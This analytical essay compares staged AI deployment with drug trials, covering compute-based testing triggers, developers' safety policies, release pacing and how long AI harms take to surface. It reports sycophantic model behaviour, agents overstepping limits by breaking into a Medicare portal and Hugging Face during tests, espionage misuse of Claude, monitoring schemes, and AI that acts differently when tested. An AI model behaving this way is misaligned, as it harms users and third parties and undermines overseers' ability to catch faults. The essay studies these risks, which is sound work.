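Effective compute measures what a developer puts into a model, but the model's danger depends on what people can do with it. Suppose a harmful project has 50 stages that must all succeed, and every fourfold increase in effective compute halves the model's error rate at each stage.

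| Effective compute | Success at one stage | Success at all 50 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95% | 8% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 64 | 98.75% | 53% |

In this invented example, the first fourfold step adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of completing the project, the second about 20 and the third about 25. The same steps add 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25 to the score on a test of single stages. A developer who watched only that test would think progress was slowing while the danger was growing fastest. Any task that needs many successes in a row behaves like this.

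Capabilities also improve at different rates in different fields. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as a reason for assessing cyber security, weapons and other dangers separately. A twofold increase might barely change a model's ability in chemistry while making it much better at breaking into computers.

Some gains in capability need hardly any training. In a hypothetical scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff discover a better way of prompting models. They now forecast that the next model will reach the highest risk level for cyber attacks within six months, so the company stops training it until enough protections are in place. Flight test engineers similarly extrapolate damping to the next speed before the pilot accelerates. In both fields, extrapolation can miss abrupt changes. The blogger thezvi warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that learning from one deployment to the next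 is most likely to fail in the most dangerous situations, where something discontinuous happens.

A developer can take a dangerous step without changing the model or its effective compute. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone with suitable computers can remove the safeguards.

### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests to deployment and sets no compute interval between them. The company tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only employees will use it. It tests again if it publishes a model's weights, lets customers fine-tune the model or adds important features that make the earlier assessment out of date.

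One reason for the change was that models had begun to gain new abilities from better reasoning, with less training than before. Releases were also becoming more frequent. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests to run on each new model, and slower expert investigations to check those tests. It treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

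Tying tests to deployment catches changes that tests triggered by a compute multiple would miss, but it gives less assurance about models still in training. OpenAI commits to testing a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. If a forecast underestimates that risk, OpenAI could skip the test that would have corrected the forecast.

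Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger longer, then rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

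"Significantly more capable" can cover gains from any source, which is an improvement on counting compute. But Anthropic decides what is significant, so outsiders can't tell in advance when the next analysis is due. The old rule was only partly better in this respect, since outsiders couldn't calculate a company's effective compute without its private data.

The rewrite also changed what happens if a step looks too dangerous. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed from the first version to pausing if it could not protect a model adequately before the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole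 industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations unless others do too.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not stop the others from taking the next step. It also means that the hardest condition in the policy now depends on what rivals do. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

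### How quickly one model follows another

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. If it rose at an even pace, it would gain about two points in seven weeks, which was roughly the median time a model held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026.

A company's own steps can be larger than the steps between successive leading models. If three companies take the lead in turn, and each new leader is two index points ahead of the last, each company's new model is six points ahead of its own previous one. Each company's testers then have to assess a six-point step, although the public sees three steps of two points. Index points also don't measure danger, for the same reason that multiples of compute don't.

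The median of seven weeks between changes of leader is short compared with the reporting schedules. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are 13 to 26 weeks apart, long enough for two to four changes at that pace. The extra analyses are meant to cover important models that appear between reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a sharp increase in the pace of AI progress as a danger in itself. A doubling of the rate of progress can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, if automation is a plausible cause. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement if, for several months, it allows new generations to be developed in one-fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example in four weeks. At that speed, a company that reported every three to six months would produce about three to six generations between reports.

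OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would first take a smaller step, training and evaluating models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The large run started ten days later. Small runs can expose a fault cheaply, but they can't show behaviour that appears only at full scale.

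By November, OpenAI wanted the whole industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

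OpenAI suggested locating the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives it a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better.

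Perplexity measures the trained model directly, whereas effective compute measures the inputs. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains had already made compute a poor guide. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which could cover some of what it misses.

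Common thresholds would matter most for reducing the competitive disadvantage of waiting. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. The median lead is seven weeks, so if the leading company is the only one to wait six weeks, it may lose first place. If all the leading companies waited, none would fall behind the others.

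### From GPT-2 to restricted access

A developer can also limit the danger of a trained model by controlling its release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote fluent passages of text. The company was concerned that people might use it for spam and false news, so it published the smallest version in February and larger ones over the next nine months, measuring their size in parameters (also called weights). In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of text from three of the versions on a ten-point scale.

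| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Step ratio | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 2.0 | 6.91 |

The last two steps increased the parameter count by similar ratios, but the first of them raised credibility by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the parameter counts, and it made the final step look less worrying.

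OpenAI also used the waiting time to give the larger versions to outside researchers before publishing them. One group found that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. When it published that version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

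The lack of evidence of misuse was only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI could not see what people did with GPT-2 on their own computers, and misuse of a small version might not show what a larger one made possible. Each release was also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Companies that run a model on their own machines can monitor how customers use it and withdraw access, so they can reverse a step that goes wrong.

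In 2026 several developers restricted their most capable models at first, including Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. This stage can be brief, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber security. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

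Two days later, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the following days, according to the launch announcement. A few days is long enough to find technical faults and obvious ways around the safeguards, but most organisations need longer to repair flaws that a new model has helped them find.

OpenAI's public version, however, refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI could therefore add users quickly while restricting the most dangerous use. Anthropic's policy similarly applies filters to most users and exempts trusted ones.

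Restrictions of this kind need not be a step towards general access. A company could keep them for as long as the capability remained dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists trust-based access as a safeguard, which works if the people admitted will not misuse the model. Because these people are admitted on the basis of trust, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what would happen if everyone were admitted.

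### What a small group of users can reveal

Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, and a developer expands access in tenfold steps without vetting anyone.

| Users | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | More than 99.9% |

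The first two stages would probably be uneventful, and the developer would learn almost nothing about attackers. If it then jumped from 10,000 users to 10 million, it would expect 100 attackers at once. Vetting makes the early stages safer but even less informative, because it removes the people whose behaviour matters most. Developers can learn some of what these stages miss by paying experts to attack the safeguards before release.

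A small group is much better at revealing faults that affect nearly every user, just as a sentinel participant is much better at revealing a reaction that nearly everyone has. If a model mistakenly deletes files in one task out of 1,000, then 1,000 users who each give it ten tasks will see about ten errors. The same group could also encounter failures that come from the model, such as unauthorised actions, since these don't depend on a malicious user.

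Employees usually encounter those failures first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Researchers first keep the model in isolated computer environments. Staff then use it in their own work while the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, the company releases it to customers.

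The number of people with access is a poor measure of exposure in the early stages, because a few researchers can run thousands of copies of a model with access to tools. OpenAI therefore monitors what the models do. From August 2026, it required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule one out within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers.

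Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

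## How long AI harms take to become visible

OpenAI's internal tests caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Other AI failures have come to light only after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, or months after the test in which they occurred. The delay has four parts:

- from release or first use to the onset of harm
- from onset to detection, when somebody notices that something is wrong
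- from detection to attribution, when somebody traces the harm to the AI system
- from attribution to public disclosure

The time from release to onset includes the latency but can be longer, because many people start using a model well after its release. The time from onset to attribution is the detection lag. Public disclosure matters more for AI than inside a drug trial, where the team that finds a side effect also decides on the next dose. With AI, rival developers, customers and governments also make decisions, and most of them learn of a harm only when somebody makes it public.

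### Harms after public release

An empty cell means that the date is unknown or that nobody has established the link.

| Case | Release or first use | Onset | Detection | Attribution | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | By 28 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 |
| Deaths at issue in chatbot lawsuits | | | | | From 2024 |
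| Espionage using Claude | | | Mid-September 2025 | By late September 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Employment gap for young workers | 2022 (ChatGPT) | | | | By August 2026 |

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first public statement to 29 April, five days after the rollout began.

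The fault was found quickly, partly because it showed in ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had many users, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A longer trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that training on those same ratings had helped make the model flattering. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the favourable numbers.

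OpenAI detected a change in the model's behaviour in three days, not an injury to anyone. It acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health or make them emotionally dependent. Those effects could take much longer to appear.

### Deaths and mental-health crises

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes news reports from 2024 to 2026 about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Many had exchanged thousands of messages with the chatbots. Wrongful-death lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental-health problems. The fact that people died after these conversations does not prove that a chatbot contributed to their deaths. In January 2026, according to CNN, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits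 of this kind, which does not establish whether the allegations are true.

Suicides are hard to attribute to chatbots because suicide has many causes. In the United States, about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If 100 million chatbot users had that average risk, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause another 140 deaths a year, which is within the chance variation from year to year. Investigators can examine an individual's conversations for evidence, but they would not be able to detect an effect of that size from overall death counts.

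OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that, among ChatGPT users active in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of distress while using it, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week, but many might have been just as distressed without it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who did not use it, or follow the same people over time.

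The percentages are also sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose 1,500 of every million users really show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector recognises 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If the false-alarm rate rose to 0.2%, the total number flagged would increase by more than 40% without any change in the users. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

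Long conversations add to the delay. A test that sends a chatbot one message and checks the reply covers only a very short period. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable over long conversations and across separate ones. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some signs of risk become clear only over time because they are spread across many messages. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. That estimate measures the models' replies, which can improve before anyone knows how earlier replies affected users.

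### Espionage and employment

Attackers try to avoid detection, so it is often unknown when deliberate misuse began. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out its extent while banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

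Anthropic's report doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't calculate how long detection took. The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, and a smaller operation might have lasted longer. Anthropic could detect the campaign only because Claude runs on systems the company can monitor, unlike a model with published weights.

Employment effects are even harder to date. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. One explanation is that employers use AI for work they used to give to beginners.

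Other explanations fit the timing too. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and many technology companies then cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both could have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI. If interest rates were the main cause, the gap should narrow when they fall. If AI was the main cause, the gap should persist and be widest in firms that use AI most. Economists may need several years of data to tell these explanations apart, and companies will release many more AI models in that time.

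### Incidents during tests and internal use

In each of the next four incidents, a developer's models gained access to outside systems during a test or other internal work. None of these incidents followed a public release.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Attribution | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | | | 30 July 2026 |
| Google's test | May 2026 | | | September 2026 |
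| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 23 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (attack); late July (OpenAI's role) |

The Medicare case has the most detailed record. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal that publishes health statistics and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, or 19 June in Australia.

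Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to email the agency.

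OpenAI spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to a public inbox that Australian staff checked once a day, so they first saw it almost 36 hours later. They began to check the vulnerability on 14 September, after a weekend, and reported the incident to the national cyber security centre the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports the prime minister's public announcement in New York, which came 97 days after the break-in.

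On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports. The Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. The framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware attributes to security concerns. Publishing an unrepaired weakness could help other attackers, but that is no reason to delay telling the owner, who has to repair it.

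The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked the company, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. One likely reason for the speed is that many agents took part and Hugging Face noticed. In the Medicare case, Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

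OpenAI's new monitoring system, which has a 30-minute target for alerts, could remove most of the 55-day delay if it detects such a break-in. It would not by itself shorten the 29 days before the email.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident was in April, so it took about three to four months to become public. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a cyber security test, which the Ukrainian site BZH Life dates to May 2026. Without detection dates, it is unclear whether the developers were slow to notice the incidents or slow to publish them.

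### Why exposure rises after release

A model's release date is a poor starting point for measuring how long harms take to appear, because most of its users may arrive much later. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues compiled, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They estimate that the number of people in the United States using chatbots each week grew from 34 million to 243 million over the same 23 months.

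Such fast growth makes slow harms hard to see. If US use grew at a constant rate, it rose by about 9% a month, so December 2024 had about 36% as many users as December 2025. Even if none of the earlier users had stopped, only about a third of the December 2025 users would have been using chatbots for at least a year. If a harm takes a year to develop, the other two-thirds would not have had time to show it. Stopping new use at the first warning would not undo their exposure, just as stopping a drug trial would not undo the doses given to other participants while the first person's reaction was still developing.

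A model can also become more capable after release. Users discover better prompts, such as instructions to divide a task into parts and check each one. Programmers connect the model to tools that let it search for information, run code or remember earlier work. Others can fine-tune the model if the developer allows it or publishes the weights.

Repeated attempts can have a large effect by themselves. Suppose a model completes a task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If a user adds a tool that recognises a correct result, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

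1 − 0.98^k.

This is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100, with the same model weights throughout. In the earlier example of a 50-stage project, a tool that corrected half of the model's mistakes would help as much as quadrupling effective compute.

In the espionage campaign, the attackers combined Claude mostly with ordinary, widely available software. Anthropic concluded that abilities of this kind increasingly come from combining existing tools, and could therefore spread quickly. If a dangerous use depends on a tool built a year after the model's release, the harm can't begin before then, even if using the tool causes harm immediately.

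Developers also change models after releasing them. Before the faulty update, GPT-4o had been available for almost a year, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update can introduce a fault that earlier users could not have encountered, so months without trouble under the same model name are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

### What incident databases measure

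The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) shows that the database records when an incident happened, when each report appeared and when somebody submitted the report. Researchers can use the first two dates to calculate the time from the onset of harm to public disclosure, but not the time from the AI system's release to onset.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reporting delays for two kinds of incident. For self-driving vehicles, the average delay was 170 days. The paper's fitted curve implies a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports probably account for much of the average. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) since 2021, the median delay was one day and the average was 17 days. Reports of 97.7% of these deepfake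 incidents appeared within four months.

The deepfake figures probably make reporting look faster than it is. The data end in September 2025, so an incident from early 2025 that takes two years to surface can't yet be in them. Many incidents from before 2019 took several years to surface. Abraham and colleagues also exclude any delay above five years as invalid, which removes the slowest discoveries along with the errors.

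To estimate how many recent incidents are still unreported, they use a method from disease surveillance called nowcasting. The calculation is

estimated incidents = incidents reported so far / share normally reported by now.

If 20% of incidents normally become public within a month, 10 reports in the first month suggest 50 incidents. This estimate depends on new incidents surfacing at the same speed as old ones. If nobody has reported a harm yet, the estimate is zero, however many incidents have occurred.

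California's collision reports provide a check on the news-based data, because companies testing self-driving vehicles there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's monthly counts and found a weak correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, so late reporting explains little of the mismatch. The database never showed more than four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Some difference is expected, because the database also includes incidents from outside California and incidents other than collisions.

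News coverage can increase even as the harm decreases. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell to almost zero. The number of incidents in the database rose over the following months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage.

Private harms are even less likely to appear. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then combined OpenAI's percentages with estimates of chatbot use in the United States.

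| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the average conversation became safer while the number of bad responses rose, because use grew faster than safety improved. Mengesha and colleagues give this pattern a probability of only 59%. The totals are also probably too high, because they rely on failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI warns that those rates do not represent ordinary use. But even if the estimate for 2024 were 100 times too high, there would still have been 24,000 conversations with bad responses, compared with two entries in the database.

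*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that reporting to the two main public databases is voluntary and carries no incentive. Developers hold much better records of their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the databases can include only what somebody has published or submitted. Mengesha and colleagues note that news reports favour sudden, dramatic events, especially those covered in English, over harms that build up slowly across many people. A database of news reports could therefore show short delays mainly because the slow harms are missing.

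New laws close only part of this gap. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California requires a few leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the reports to be public, so officials may learn of a harm long before other developers or users do.

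Abraham and colleagues suggest mandatory reporting deadlines, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. If the deadline ran from the developer's discovery, even 15 days would have roughly halved the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare break-in and its email. It would not have shortened the earlier wait of up to 55 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident.

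## How far the comparison with AI holds

Giving more people access to an AI model is fairly close to a drug trial, because the model stays largely the same while the number of users grows. Building a more capable model is more like giving each cohort a new drug.

### Part by part

Developers once promised to repeat their tests each time effective compute grew by a set multiple. That multiple was the nearest AI counterpart to a step ratio, but it never limited how large a step could be. OpenAI now sets conditions for taking a step. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability need them during development too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier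 AI Safety Policies* lists a similar commitment among developers to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready. There is no maximum step, and setting one would require an agreed unit that tracks danger.

Selected partners are roughly equivalent to sentinels. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to such partners first. But OpenAI planned to give paying users access to GPT-6 Astra within days, which left little time to review what the first organisations had found. Trusted partners' use of a model also reveals little about misuse.

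Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something like a stagger interval in November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Unlike a stagger interval in a drug trial, which protects the next participant, this wait slows a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, and it does not space out the people who use the model.

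Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

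Developers watch for harm after release. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes using automated classifiers and human review to find misuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic base their next steps on tests, reports and safeguards, and do not require themselves to wait for a set observation period before releasing the next model.

Some of this monitoring could provide early markers. OpenAI runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. But developers have few confirmed harms to check their markers against, whereas doctors could check their marker for Skysona against ten confirmed cancers. A detector for break-ins also wouldn't detect users becoming dependent on a chatbot.

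A developer can also put a model through simulated tasks before customers use it, as engineers load a test airframe ahead of the fleet, but it is hard to keep the simulations ahead of customer use. Suppose a developer simulates two million tasks and, following the airframe rule of half the test cycles, allows customers one million. If ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users each gave the model one task a week, they would reach that limit in about 12 minutes.

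The aircraft rule applies to each aircraft separately because each one wears out on its own. A model doesn't wear out, but the chance of encountering a rare fault grows with the total number of tasks. Simulations also can't shorten the months it takes a person to come to rely on a chatbot.

### Arguments for gradual deployment

OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) names iterative deployment as one of the foundations of the company's safety framework. OpenAI releases a model, observes how people use it and applies what it learns to later versions. It told the OECD that it responds to patterns of misuse as they emerge and uses the lessons to strengthen its models' defences.

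The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports part of this argument, because ordinary use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But a trial with a small group of users had also missed it, so the case is better evidence for watching real use than for taking small steps.

Amodei wants an outside authority to control some of the steps. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Diario TI adds that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could then block the model's training, internal use or release.

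Amodei compares the proposal with the compulsory rules for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored a voluntary system could endanger the public. Like drug regulation, the proposal would let someone other than the maker refuse the next step, but it does not set the capability thresholds, and its fixed wait applies only to using one model to develop another.

The speed of AI progress is a problem for any approval system. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that political institutions move much more slowly than AI, noting that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A six-month review would be useless if newer models could bypass it, but a compulsory review would delay those models too.

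### Objections and replies

A drug is the same substance at every dose, but each AI model is a new system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written, evidence-based safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI accepts that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as the ones used in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A good result with one model is therefore weak evidence about a much more capable one.

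But a drug can also behave differently at a higher dose, for example by acting on other enzymes, as researchers suspect BIA 10-2474 did. Successive models may share data and training methods, so results from one can offer some guidance about the next. The objection is weak when a developer gives more people access to an unchanged model.

An online service can also reach millions of people almost at once, while a trial cohort may have only eight. A developer can expand access more slowly, but it risks losing ground to competitors if it does so alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and he thought this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

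The comparison is weaker for published weights, because nobody can recall them. This limit doesn't apply to models that run only on the developer's machines, unless someone steals the weights. Gene therapy trials manage an irreversible step by treating few people at first and following them for years. A developer could similarly offer a model through its own service for a long time before publishing the weights. That would reveal faults in ordinary use, but not what people would do once they had removed the safeguards.

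Unlike side effects, attackers adapt to the precautions taken against them. If 3,000 people use a model for a month without serious misuse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 users for that month's rate of serious misuse. The bound no longer applies if someone then publishes a way around the safeguards. Developers can also adapt, by attacking their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they find, but only while they can still change the safeguards. This is another reason to treat publishing the weights as a separate and larger step.

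Staged escalation assumes that warning signs appear before serious harm. That assumption fails for an AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test, so developers also need safeguards that don't depend on test results.

### Three or four successors before the first signal

Suppose a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, roughly the recent median, and a harm surfaces after 26 weeks of use. Three successors, released in weeks 7, 14 and 21, are already out when the harm surfaces in the first users. A fourth comes out in week 28, before the harm surfaces in anyone who started using the original model more than two weeks after its release.

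Anthropic's own releases can come just as close together. Tech Trenches dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days later. The models are from different product lines, but one customer could easily have used all three.

By week 26, a user may have used four models in turn from several companies. As in a cancer trial that raises each patient's own dose, investigators may be unable to tell whether the latest exposure or the cumulative exposure caused the harm. If all four models share the fault, withdrawing the first won't stop the harm. If a later model happens to have corrected the fault, the developer may spend months repairing a problem that no longer affects users.

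A developer could separate the effects of two models by keeping some randomly chosen users on the old version while others move to the new one. Suppose a health problem affects one person in 1,000 over six months anyway, and the new model raises the rate by a tenth. With a million people in each group, researchers would expect 1,000 cases in one and 1,100 in the other. That difference is about 2.2 times the standard deviation expected from chance. With 100,000 in each group, they would expect 100 and 110 cases, and chance could easily explain the difference. Users who also talk to rival chatbots would make the effect even harder to detect.

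Waiting longer between releases would reduce the overlap. With a gap of 90 days, two successors would still appear before a signal that takes six months to emerge, and only a gap of more than six months would prevent any from appearing first. But if research continued at its recent pace, each step would be larger. A 26-week gap would produce a step of about seven points on Epoch's index instead of two. A longer wait therefore also needs a limit on the size of the next step.

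Waiting reveals only some harms. Six months of observation could show whether long-term use makes people dependent, but it might miss a danger that begins only when someone builds a new tool, or a break-in like the Medicare one, which stays hidden until someone examines the logs.

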